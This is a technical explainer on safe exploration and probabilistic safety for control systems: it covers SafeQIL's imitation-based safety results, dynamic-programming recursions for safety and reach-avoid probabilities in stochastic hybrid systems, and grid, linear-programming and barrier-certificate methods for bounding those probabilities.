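The method relies on the agent's initial beliefs instead of an expert's demonstrations. For the rover, these beliefs are that the heights of different squares are independent and that only the slope determines where it can drive. If loose sand can trap the rover on level ground, the calculated probability of return may be 98% when the true probability is far lower.

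Other methods impose a stricter condition on every state instead of an average. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent enters a state only if it has a path back to an initial safe set through states it has already judged safe. The probability that every state it visits meets the safety threshold is at least a chosen value. This guarantee fails from the start if the initial safe set wrongly includes a dangerous state. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses a return policy that has a non-zero chance of getting back from every state in a safe region without leaving the region. If the region is finite and the policy never leaves it, the agent will eventually return with probability 1.

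### When nobody has written down the constraints

Moldovan and Abbeel could tell the rover which slopes to avoid, but in many tasks experts follow rules they can't state precisely. The learner then has the rewards and the expert's demonstrations, but not the costs that a constrained MDP requires.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a way to estimate the missing costs from an expert's demonstrations. A typical method first fits a cost function that assigns low cost to the expert's runs and high cost to other runs that earn more reward, assuming the expert had a reason to avoid them. It then finds the best policy under that cost function and repeats both steps. Usually, more than one cost function fits the demonstrations. For example, a driver may have avoided a street because it was closed or because it was slow. Many methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that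 explains the demonstrations.

Some of these methods score a whole run by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe, so a run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 scores only 0.37. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue that this makes the learner too cautious and gives it no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges states one at a time and doesn't try to recover the constraints.

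SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate φ(x), the probability that state x comes from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own runs. It then mixes the task reward r with a penalty for unfamiliar states:

R(x, u) = φ(x) r(x, u) + (1 − φ(x)) log φ(x).

Suppose an action earns a task reward of 1. The mixed reward is about 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9 and about −1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. Because Q-values add up future rewards, an action in an unfamiliar state can still have a high value if it leads back to familiar ones.

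SafeQIL also limits the Q-values of unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds a similar state in the demonstrations and penalises any Q-value above the estimated value of what the expert did there. This stops the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable safe one. The text describes the chosen state as the closest, but the printed formula minimises cosine similarity, which would select the least similar state. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a version of the limit for a classifier that outputs only yes or no, and they acknowledge that it may not hold for one that outputs a probability, as SafeQIL's does.

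### SafeQIL against its demonstrator

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each task, a person controlled the robot with a keyboard and recorded 40 safe runs. The table compares SafeQIL with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on, trained without any constraint. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | SafeQIL cost | SAC cost | SafeQIL reward | SAC reward | Demonstrator's reward |
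|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal (PointGoal1) | 34.2 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries (PointCircle2) | 29.3 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons (CarButton1) | 70.1 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object (CarPush2) | 57.2 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but its cost was still above 25, the benchmark's usual limit, on all four tasks. The demonstrator's cost was 0 on every task, and it earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73, larger than the mean, so the result depends heavily on the training run.

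SafeQIL's results against other methods are mixed. VICRL, which infers constraints, had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks. Its reward was almost the same as SafeQIL's on the circling task, but fell to −14.1 on the button task and −9.1 on the pushing task. Papadopoulos and Vouros therefore compare methods mainly by the trade-off between cost and reward, and they tuned the methods' settings to improve it. The tuning required measuring costs, which a user who doesn't know the constraints can't do, so she may get worse results.

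It is also unclear how much the limit on Q-values contributes. On the goal task, removing the limit lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3. Papadopoulos and Vouros keep it because the cost varied more without it, but three training runs are few for judging variability. The evidence for the penalty on unfamiliar states is stronger, since removing that penalty raised the cost to 45.0 and lowered the reward to 1.1.

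SafeQIL assumes that the demonstrations are safe and cover the states the learner will need. If they leave out a harmless shortcut, the learner is penalized for using it, much as PI-SRL classes every unknown state as risky. If the demonstrator drives through a hazard, the classifier learns to treat the hazard as familiar, and SafeQIL gives the learner the full task reward there. PI-SRL can at least hand control back to its baseline in an unfamiliar state. SafeQIL has only recorded runs, so its learner has to work out how to get back.

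Even safe demonstrations can raise a learner's cost if they are inconsistent. On the pushing task, SafeQIL's cost rose from 57 with 40 demonstrations to 100 with 160, and was still 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy changed over several days of recording, so that similar states came with conflicting actions. They didn't test this explanation, but they suggest giving the learner a memory of the run so far, which could help it recognise which strategy the demonstrator was following.

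## The probability of staying safe or reaching a target in a hybrid system

PI-SRL and SafeQIL rely on a safe controller or an expert's demonstrations because their learners have no model of the system. An engineer who has a model can calculate the probability of staying safe before the system runs and find the policy that maximizes it. The model is often a stochastic hybrid system, a random system whose state combines a discrete mode with continuous variables. In a heated room, for example, the heater's mode is on or off, and the temperature can take any value in a range.

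### Modes, temperatures and resets

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define such a system for time that advances in steps. Its state s is a pair (q, x), where q is the mode and x is the list of continuous variables. The number of continuous variables may differ between modes. Three probability distributions, or kernels, describe one step:

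- The mode kernel gives the probability of each possible next mode, given the current state and the control input.
- The continuous kernel gives the distribution of the next continuous state if the mode stays the same.
- The reset kernel gives this distribution if the mode changes. A second control input may influence it.

The reset kernel matters when the continuous variables jump as the mode changes. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, the speeds of its joints change almost instantly. The mode kernel covers both random and forced mode changes. If a heater breaks down with probability 0.01 in each step, the kernel includes that probability at every temperature. If a cut-out always switches the heater off above 25 degrees, the probability of staying on is zero at those temperatures.

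Abate and colleagues use the example of a building that can heat only one room at a time. With two rooms there are three modes: heating room 1, heating room 2 and off. The controller commands one of these modes at each step. A command to change mode succeeds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the mode stays the same, and with probability 0.1 the system switches to the third mode instead. A command to stay in the current mode always works.

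Each step lasts 10 minutes, and it is 6 degrees Celsius outside. If the rooms have temperatures x1 and x2, the temperature of room 1 one step later is

x1 + 0.022 (x2 − x1) + 0.0167 (6 − x1) + h + noise.

The second term is the heat that flows in from the other room, and the third is the heat lost to the outside. The heating term h is 0.8 when the system is heating room 1 and 0 otherwise. The noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.24 degrees. When both rooms are at 20 degrees, room 1 cools by 0.23 degrees per step on average without heating and warms by 0.57 degrees with it. Switching doesn't make the temperature jump, so the reset kernel is the same as the continuous kernel. During the step when the mode changes, the temperature still follows the old mode.

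Together, the kernels give the probability of each next state, given the current state and control inputs. A discrete-time stochastic hybrid system is therefore an MDP, so dynamic programming applies to it.

### A product instead of a sum

The safety probability is the probability that the state stays inside a given safe set throughout a horizon of N steps. Let I(s) be the indicator that the state s is in the safe set. The product I(s(0)) × I(s(1)) × … × I(s(N)) is 1 if every state in the run is safe, and a single unsafe state makes it 0. Its expectation is therefore the safety probability:

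P(every state from time 0 to time N is safe) = E[I(s(0)) × I(s(1)) × … × I(s(N))].

To compute it, let V(t, s) be the highest probability of being safe from time t to the end, given that the system is in state s at time t. At the end, V(N, s) = I(s). At any earlier time, the first factor, I(s), is known as soon as s is known, so it comes out of the expectation. The factors that remain depend only on the next state and what follows it, and their expectation is the average of V(t+1, s′) over the next state s′. This gives the recursion

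V(t, s) = I(s) × the maximum over u of E[V(t+1, s′)], for t = N−1, …, 1, 0,

where u stands for all the control inputs at that step.

Past costs in a sum add the same constant to every option, whereas past factors in this product multiply every option by the same number. That number is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 if it hasn't. If it is 1, the best action maximises the rest of the product. If it is 0, all actions are equally good because the run has already failed. The controller can therefore choose the same action in both cases without remembering whether the run has failed. Abate and colleagues also derive a recursion for the lowest probability of leaving the safe set, and prove that it always gives 1 − V.

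A policy that attains the maximum doesn't always exist. Suppose a valve can open to any fraction from 0 to 1 and the probability of staying safe equals that fraction, except that a fully open valve jams and the system fails. The controller can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to 1 but can't make it equal 1. Abate and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, for every safe state, time and number λ, the set of inputs for which E[V(t+1, s′)] is at least λ is compact. For inputs that are lists of numbers, this means closed and bounded. In the valve example, the set includes fractions arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself, so it isn't closed. A finite set of inputs, such as the three heating commands, always meets the condition. Even when no policy attains the maximum, some Markov policy comes within any chosen margin of it.

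The recursion computes the best safety probability for every initial state at once. The states from which the system can stay safe with probability at least η form the set

{s : V(0, s) ≥ η}.

A higher η makes this set smaller or leaves it unchanged. The set contains every state that any other policy keeps safe with probability at least η, because no policy can do better than V.

### Two states and two steps

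Consider a system with two safe states, A and B, and a failure state that it can't leave. From A, it stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. At B, the controller has two options. "Push" returns the system to A with probability 0.7 and sends it to the failure state with probability 0.3. "Hold" keeps it in B with probability 0.8 and sends it to the failure state with probability 0.2.

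With one step left, a system at A is certain to stay safe. At B, push succeeds with probability 0.7 and hold with 0.8, so hold is better. With two steps left, the value of A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. At B, push has value 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 and hold has value 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so push is better. The table adds a third step.

| Steps left | Best safety probability from A | Push at B | Hold at B | Best action at B |
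|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Hold |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Push |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.686 | 0.56 | Push |

Push is riskier at first but takes the system to a safer state, so it is worthwhile only if there is time left to benefit. Over two steps, the set of initial states that are safe with probability at least 0.95 contains only A. At a level of 0.7 it contains both states, and at 0.99 it is empty.

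The switch to hold in the last step depends on the choice of horizon. If the system keeps running after that step, it is still in B and worse off than if it had pushed successfully. A controller that repeatedly planned one step ahead would always hold at B, and would survive ten steps from there with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Always pushing gives 55.7%, and the best policy, which pushes until the last step and then holds, gives 56.2%. A fixed rule can therefore be almost as good as the best policy if it is computed over a long enough horizon.

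### Ten hours in two rooms

Abate and colleagues computed the policy most likely to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22 degrees for 60 steps (ten hours). As in the example with A and B, the best command for each state hardly changed until the last few steps, so using the first step's rule throughout would be nearly as safe.

Abate and colleagues plotted the sets of initial temperatures that were safe with probabilities from 0.5 to 0.97. The sets were lopsided because the building tends to cool. In simulated runs under the best policy, most temperatures moved towards the middle of the range, and the runs that left the range had started near its edge. Abate and colleagues attribute these failures partly to noise and partly to the delay in switching. For example, if both rooms start at 17.7 degrees with the heating off, their average temperature after one step is just above 17.5. No command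 can affect that step, so the probability that both rooms are still in range after it is about 26%.

A room that drops to 17.4 degrees can warm up again, but the recursion counts the run as a failure and assigns the value 0 to every command from then on, so it gives no basis for choosing between commands. An engineer who uses such a policy needs a separate rule for getting back into the safe set.

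The safe set can also vary with time. To allow a colder building at night, the engineer uses a different indicator for the night-time steps. Abate and colleagues suggest steering a system towards an operating point in a similar way, by gradually shrinking the safe set around that point. The engineer can also limit the number of switches by adding a count of the switches so far to the state. With a limit of ten, the count has 11 permitted values, so the computation must cover 11 times as many states.

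### Reaching a target first

A system often has to reach a target as well as stay safe. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its depot is safe but makes no deliveries. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a target set before leaving the safe set. *Verification of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extended the recursion to this problem.

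For each time j, take the indicator that the system is in the target at time j and was safe but outside the target at every earlier time. At most one of these indicators can be 1, because a run reaches the target for the first time only once. Their sum is therefore 1 if the run succeeds within the horizon and 0 otherwise, and its expectation is the reach-avoid probability. If the target lies inside the safe set, the recursion for the highest such probability is

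- V(t, s) = 1 if s is in the target;
- V(t, s) = 0 if s is outside the safe set;
- V(t, s) = the maximum over u of E[V(t+1, s′)] for any other s, if t is less than N.

At time N, a state that is safe but outside the target has the value 0, because time has run out.

This change in the objective can change the best action. Suppose the system starts in B and the task is to reach A before failing. With one step left, push succeeds with probability 0.7 and hold can't succeed, so the controller should push, although hold was better for staying safe.

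A run that has reached the target counts as a success whatever it does next. Summers and Lygeros also treat a stricter version in which the system must stay safe until the final time and be in the target at that time. The recursion for this version is the same as for the safety probability, except that V(N, s) is 1 only for states in the target.

If there is no deadline, the time left never changes, and the best policy can use the same rule at every step. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves that such a policy exists and doesn't need to randomise. The conditions for the proof include a compact set of allowed actions in each state and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and the action. Every run must also eventually reach the target or leave the safe set. The equation for the best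 probability then has no time index, and the same function appears on both sides. For the earlier example of a robot crossing a room, it gives a probability of 0.75 of reaching the door, which is 1 minus the collision risk of 0.25.

Chatterjee and colleagues had previously studied the reverse problem, in which a system starts outside a target set and must enter it at the lowest discounted cost. A policy that solves this problem could return a room that has become too cold to its target temperature range.

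Some tasks involve reaching several targets in a fixed order. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *Motion Planning for Continuous Time Stochastic Processes*, study these tasks for continuous-time systems, with a separate safe region for each stage. They look for the initial states from which some control completes the whole sequence with a probability above a given level. For systems driven by continuous random noise, they replace the step-by-step recursion with a series of partial differential equations, where the solution of each equation supplies the boundary values for the next.

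### An opponent who moves second

A probability is a natural way to describe wind or sensor noise, but less so for another pilot, whose intentions may be unknown. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control of Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, therefore add an adversary who tries to stop the controller from succeeding. At each step the controller chooses an action u, and the adversary sees u before choosing its own action d. In the reach-avoid recursion, the last case becomes

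V(t, s) = the maximum over u of the minimum over d of E[V(t+1, s′)].

The result is the highest success probability that the controller can guarantee, whatever the adversary does. Ding and colleagues prove that both sides have optimal strategies that don't randomise if their action sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with their actions. The probabilities can still jump as the state changes, for example when a cut-out switches off a heater.

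The order of moves can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, a number v changes in one step to v/2 + u + d + noise. The controller chooses u and the adversary chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and the noise is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The target is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. Suppose v is 0.5 and one step is left. The controller's best choice is u = −0.25, which cancels v/2. The adversary then chooses d = 1 or d = −1, and the noise brings the number back to the target with probability 1/8. If the adversary had to choose first, the controller could respond to that choice, and the probability would be 1/4, the same as with no adversary. If the two sides chose at the same time, they might have to randomise, as players do in rock-paper-scissors.

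In the main case study, two aircraft fly at 6 nautical miles per minute. In each 15-second step, each aircraft flies straight or turns left or right at 1 degree per second. The wind is random, and the second aircraft is the adversary. The first aircraft has to stay at least 5 nautical miles from the second for two and a half minutes. Ding and colleagues computed the worst-case probability of a conflict on a grid of 121 × 81 × 73 points (about 715,000) covering the second aircraft's relative position and heading.

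They then plotted the set of starting positions and headings with a conflict probability of at least 1%. Outside this set, the first aircraft can avoid a conflict with a probability of at least 99% however the second one turns. Under the computed policy, the first aircraft can fly straight when the two are far apart, but must make an evasive turn as the second one nears the edge of the set. Given a wind forecast, a computer could do the calculation in advance and store the policy as a table for use in flight.

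The 99% is a worst case over the other pilot's turns but an average over the wind. The worst case is probably pessimistic, because the other pilot normally wants to avoid a conflict too and doesn't wait to see the first aircraft's turn before choosing the worst reply. However, the model assumes constant speeds and flight in two dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pilot who slows down. It also doesn't cover wind that behaves differently from the forecast, or more than two aircraft. For busy airspace, Ding and colleagues suggest computing the probability for each pair of aircraft and giving priority to the pairs above a threshold, but a turn that resolves one conflict could cause another.

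*Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, 2011) had applied an earlier version of the game to a small four-rotor helicopter that must hover over a moving ground vehicle. Along each horizontal axis, the helicopter has one second to get within 0.2 metres of the vehicle's position and 0.2 metres per second of its speed. On the way, it must stay within 1.2 metres and 1 metre per second. The vehicle can accelerate by up to 0.4 metres per second squared in either direction. The helicopter can tilt by up to 10 degrees, which gives it about four times that acceleration.

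Kamgarpour and colleagues plotted the starting positions and speeds from which the helicopter has at least an 80% probability of success, whatever the vehicle does. They computed the two axes separately, so the 80% applies to each axis alone. If a run starts where the probability is exactly 80% on each axis, and the noise on the two axes is independent, the guaranteed probability of success on both is at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. It could be lower, because the helicopter has to meet the conditions on both axes at the same moment.

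### When the controller can't see the state

The recursions so far assume that the controller observes the state exactly at every step. But thermometers are noisy, and a controller may not be able to observe whether a heater has switched on. In *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) warn that a calculation that wrongly assumes exact observations may overestimate the safety probability.

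Suppose one step is left and a room is equally likely to be near the cold end or the warm end of its permitted range. Heating keeps a cold room in range with probability 0.9 and a warm room with probability 0.5. Leaving the heating off keeps a cold room in range with probability 0.6 and a warm room with certainty. A controller that could read the temperature would heat the room only if it was cold, and would succeed with probability (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. A controller that couldn't read it would succeed with probability 0.7 by heating and 0.8 by leaving the heating off. An engineer who assumed a perfect thermometer would therefore report 0.95 when the best achievable probability without a reading is 0.8.

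The usual solution is to replace the unknown state with an information state, a summary of past measurements and actions that contains everything the controller needs. When the objective is a sum of costs, the probability distribution of the current state given the measurements so far is enough. Lesser and Oishi explain that this distribution isn't enough when the objective is a product of indicators.

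In the room example, suppose the controller also knows from past measurements that the room can be warm now only if it overheated earlier. Runs with a warm room have then already failed, so only the cold room matters. Heating now gives a safety probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and leaving the heater off gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the controller should heat. The probabilities of a cold and a warm room are still one half each, but the best action has changed. This happens because a controller that can't see the state has to choose one action for both the runs that have failed and the runs that haven't. Seeing the state removes the problem, because each run is then either still safe or has already failed, in which case no action can change the result.

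The information state therefore has to record, for each possible current state, the probability that the system is there and has been safe so far. Lesser and Oishi derive a rule for updating these probabilities after each action and measurement, and prove that dynamic programming on them solves the original problem. A 2013 paper by Ding and co-authors had already reached nearly the same result by adding to the state a yes-or-no variable for whether the run has been safe so far. The objective then depends only on the final value of the enlarged state, so the ordinary distribution of the enlarged state is sufficient as the information state.

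Lesser and Oishi caution that one can't assume the simpler method, estimating the state and then using the policy designed for full knowledge, is optimal for a safety probability. The correct method is much harder to compute. For a system with 100 states, the information state is a list of 100 probabilities, and the recursion has to cover every such list that could occur. For two room temperatures, the information state is a function of the temperatures for each heating mode. They therefore expect that practical use will need either approximations or special classes of systems with exact solutions.

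## Computing those probabilities with a bounded error

The recursion for the safety probability requires a value for every state, but a room's temperature can take infinitely many values and a computer can store only finitely many. For most continuous systems, a computed safety probability is therefore an approximation. It can serve as a guarantee only if the engineer knows how far it may be from the true value, or at least whether it is too high or too low.

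Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, compare the main methods on a random walk. The state x is a single number with no control input, and each step adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. The run starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and lasts 10 steps. From the worst of these starting points, the true safety probability is 0.9884.

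### Gridding the state space

The most direct method replaces the system with a finite MDP. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes dividing the states and actions into a grid, using the centre of each cell to represent the whole cell, and computing the probability of moving from each centre to every cell under each action. The recursion can then run on the cells.

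The error comes from treating every state as if it were at the centre of its cell. To bound this error, we have to assume that nearby states behave similarly. Suppose there is a number L such that moving the current state by a distance d within its cell changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L × d, whatever the action. This is a Lipschitz condition on the transition kernel. It implies that the expectation of any function of the next state with values between 0 and 1 also changes by at most L × d.

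Let V be the exact safety probability and W the one computed on the grid. Let δ be the largest distance from any state to the centre of its cell, and let e(t) be the largest difference between V and W at time t. If the safe set consists of whole cells, e(N) = 0. At an earlier time, take a state x whose cell has centre y. For a given action, the exact recursion averages V(t+1, ·) starting from x, and the grid averages W(t+1, ·) starting from y. Moving the start from x to y changes the first average by at most Lδ, and replacing V with W then changes it by at most e(t+1). Choosing the best action on each side can't widen the gap, so e(t) ≤ Lδ + e(t+1). Over N steps this adds up to

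|V(0, x) − W(0, x)| ≤ N L δ.

The error bound is linear in both the grid width and the number of steps. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) derives a one-step term of the same form, a Lipschitz constant times the cell diameter. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) adds a second term for safe sets that don't consist of whole cells.

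For the random walk, L is about 4. With 100 cells of width 0.02, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 10 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.4, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 4,000 cells. Halving the noise would double L and the number of cells needed, so this bound requires the finest grids for the machines whose motion is easiest to predict. The bound also fails if a cell spans a heater's cut-out temperature, because the heater behaves differently on the two sides. The engineer can put a cell boundary at the cut-out, and the survey lists error bounds for other discontinuous kernels.

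Most of the 0.4 is slack, and Laurenti and Lahijanian describe a way to avoid it. For each pair of cells, the program computes the lowest and highest probability of a jump between them over all starting points in the first cell. Suppose an edge cell has safety probability 0.9 and a middle cell has safety probability 1. From some other cell, the probability of failing at the next step is between 0.02 and 0.05, of moving to the edge cell between 0.2 and 0.3, and of moving to the middle cell between 0.6 and 0.8. The least favourable probabilities that add up to 1 are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65, which give a safety probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.65 = 0.92. The most favourable are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.78, which give 0.96. Repeating this backwards in time produces a lower and an upper bound on the safety probability of every cell.

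The finite model is called an interval Markov chain, or an interval MDP if it has actions. With the same 100 cells, it gives a lower bound of 0.975 on the probability that the random walk is safe. With 20 cells, the bound drops to 0.751. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the lower bound converges to the best achievable safety probability as a uniform grid becomes finer.

### The curse of dimensionality

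As with the storm-water tanks, each added variable multiplies the number of cells. The table of transition probabilities grows even faster, because it has an entry for every pair of cells. With 100 cells per axis, a full table for one action has 100 million entries in two dimensions and 10^12 in three, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A drone state made up of position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation has 12 variables, so its grid would need 10^24 cells. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

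Several methods slow the growth. The survey describes adaptive grids, which the program refines step by step instead of making every cell the same size. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* bounds the error separately along each dimension, so a program can handle the dimensions in parallel. Other methods split a system into parts or replace it with a smaller model. Laurenti and Lahijanian mention both but conclude that the problem remains.

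### Linear programs and the side of the bound

Linear programming replaces the equations of the recursion with inequalities. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, look for functions W(t, x) on the safe set that equal 1 at time N and otherwise satisfy

W(t, x) ≥ E[I(x′) W(t+1, x′)] for every safe state x, every action and every time t < N,

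where I(x′) is 1 if the next state is safe and 0 otherwise. Every such W is at least as large as V, the highest achievable safety probability. The two are equal at time N. If W is at least V at time t+1, then W(t, x) is at least the expected value of V under every action, including the best one, and so it is at least V(t, x). Minimising the total of W over all states and times brings it down to V.

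A function above V can't certify that a design is safe. If W(0, x) = 0.9, no controller can keep the system safe with a probability above 0.9, so a requirement of 0.95 is impossible to meet. But the engineer's own controller may do much worse than 0.9, so the bound doesn't show that the design meets a requirement of 0.85.

Reversing the inequality and maximising W gives a function that lies below every policy's safety probability. This guarantee is valid but usually weak, because it must hold even for a policy that deliberately steers into the wall. An engineer who has already chosen a policy can impose the reversed inequality for that policy's actions alone. Any function that satisfies it is a lower bound on that policy's safety probability.

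These programs have infinitely many unknowns and constraints. Schmid and Lygeros restrict W to sums of bell-shaped functions and check the constraints only at randomly sampled states and actions. In their test, a robot has to reach one corner of a 50-by-50-metre room without hitting a wall. The bell-shaped functions gave higher success probabilities than a grid did. Some overestimation is expected, because W is designed to lie above the true value. But with sampled constraints, W isn't certain to lie above it, since W may violate a constraint at an unsampled state.

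The linear program was also slower. For 20 time steps on a laptop, the grid method took 4 seconds with 625 points and 90 seconds with 10,000. The linear program took 27 seconds with 25 bell-shaped functions and 5,355 seconds, about an hour and a half, with 400. The grid results are not guaranteed either. Schmid and Lygeros estimated each transition probability from 1,000 simulated moves, which leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

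### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate bounds the failure probability of a fixed policy with a single function of the state, B, and a single number, c ≥ 0. They must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x;
- E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x.

The probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps from x(0) is then at most B(x(0)) + cN.

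The traditional proof uses the theory of martingales. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give another that compares B with the value function directly. Let F(t, x) be the probability of being in an unsafe state at some time from t to N, given that the system is in x at time t. The claim is that

F(t, x) ≤ B(x) + c(N − t).

At time N, F is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, so the first two conditions give F ≤ B. Suppose the claim holds at time t+1. If x is unsafe, F(t, x) = 1 ≤ B(x). If x is safe, F(t, x) is the average of F(t+1, x′), which is at most E[B(x′)] + c(N − t − 1), and by the third condition this is at most B(x) + c(N − t). The claim therefore holds at every time, and setting t = 0 gives the bound.

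Chen and colleagues test their method on the same random walk, but with 20 steps and a start between −0.1 and 0.1. The function B(x) = x² works for this case. It is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe interval. Each step adds noise with variance 0.01, which raises the expected value of B by exactly 0.01, so c = 0.01. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.1² + 20 × 0.01 = 0.21. This bound takes a few lines of algebra instead of a grid, but it is well above the true failure probability of about 4%.

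The bound is loose because c is the largest expected rise in B anywhere in the safe set, and the certificate adds it at every step. For example, if B is the indicator of the unsafe set, it matches the value function exactly at time N. But at the edge of the safe set, the random walk has a one-half chance of leaving in the next step, so c = 0.5 and the bound is trivial after two steps. The table gives the safety probabilities that Laurenti and Lahijanian proved for their 10-step version.

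| Method | Lower bound on the safety probability |
|---|---|
| Barrier, indicator of the unsafe set | 0 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Barrier, neural network | 0.802 |
| Interval Markov chain, 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Interval Markov chain, 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The figure of 0.001 for degree 2 is misleading. The quadratic function x² gives a failure bound of 0.25² + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625 for this version, or a safety probability of at least 0.8375. The 0.001 must therefore come from the search procedure, not from a limit on what can be proved with quadratic functions. The figures for high degrees are better evidence against barriers, since raising the degree from 12 to 16 did not change the result.

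Chen and colleagues loosen the conditions to tighten the bound. They allow E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x)/α + β, where α is a positive number, so that B may grow or shrink in proportion to its size. The failure bound becomes

B(x(0))/α^N + β (1 + 1/α + … + 1/α^(N−1)).

For some α and β, this expression can fall below 1 on the unsafe set, where the failure probability is 1, and the proof fails. Earlier methods ruled this out by restricting α and β. Chen and colleagues show that, for a given unsafe state, the bound only rises or only falls with time, so they need to check it only at the two ends of the horizon.

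The improvement is small if the user tunes α well. In one example, each step multiplies x by a random factor, equally likely to be anywhere between −1.5 and 0.5. If x starts at −0.9, the exact probability that it leaves the interval from −1 to 1 within 50 steps is 0.2321. The best bound under the new conditions is 0.5891, and the best under the earlier ones is 0.5903. With α = 1.01, the new conditions give 0.5915 and the earlier ones give 0.7428, so the new conditions mainly help when α is poorly chosen. For the random walk, they do not improve on the better of the two earlier methods at any value of α tested.

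The same approach works for reach-avoid probabilities, where the certificate must lie below the value function. In the example with the random factor, the true probability of reaching the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 before leaving the safe set is 0.7708. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.2027 with polynomials of degree 2 and 0.6080 with degree 14. An earlier method proves 0.5732 with degree 14.

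### Running without end

The bound B(x(0)) + cN eventually exceeds 1 if c is positive. For the random walk, this growth correctly reflects the long-run risk. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1, so from any safe starting point the probability of being outside the interval is at least 31.7%. The probability of surviving is therefore at most 68.3% over 100 steps and at most 0.683^10, or about 2%, over 1,000 steps. Over an unlimited horizon, it is zero. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the same is true of any system with a bounded safe set and unbounded additive noise, such as normally distributed noise. The two heated rooms are one such system.

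The exception is a system with an absorbing set of states. A set is absorbing if some choice of actions keeps the system in it with probability 1. In *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) prove that, if the safe set and action sets are compact and transition probabilities vary continuously, the highest probability of staying safe over an unlimited horizon is zero from every state exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set.

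The example with the random factor has an absorbing state at 0, because 0 times anything is 0. Near 0 the noise almost disappears, so runs that come close tend to stay close. The function B(x) = x⁴ proves that some runs never leave the safe set. Its expectation after one step is 0.7625x⁴, which is no higher than x⁴, so c = 0. The failure probability from −0.9 is then at most 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 over any horizon, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.34.

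An engineer can often build an absorbing set into the design. If a delivery robot can park with its brakes on, and nothing can go wrong in the model once it has parked, a finite recursion can approximate the reach-avoid probability that it parks before a collision. Tkachev and colleagues show that if, from any starting point, the probability that the robot has neither parked nor crashed after m steps is at most b < 1, then stopping the recursion after m × n steps causes an error of at most b^n. For the earlier robot that keeps crossing the room with probability 0.6 at each step, the error after 20 steps is below 0.00004.

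Absorbing sets also complicate the computation, because they give the equation for the probability of ever failing more than one solution. The constant 1 always solves it, even for a robot that is safely parked. Tkachev and colleagues prove that the correct probability is the smallest non-negative solution.

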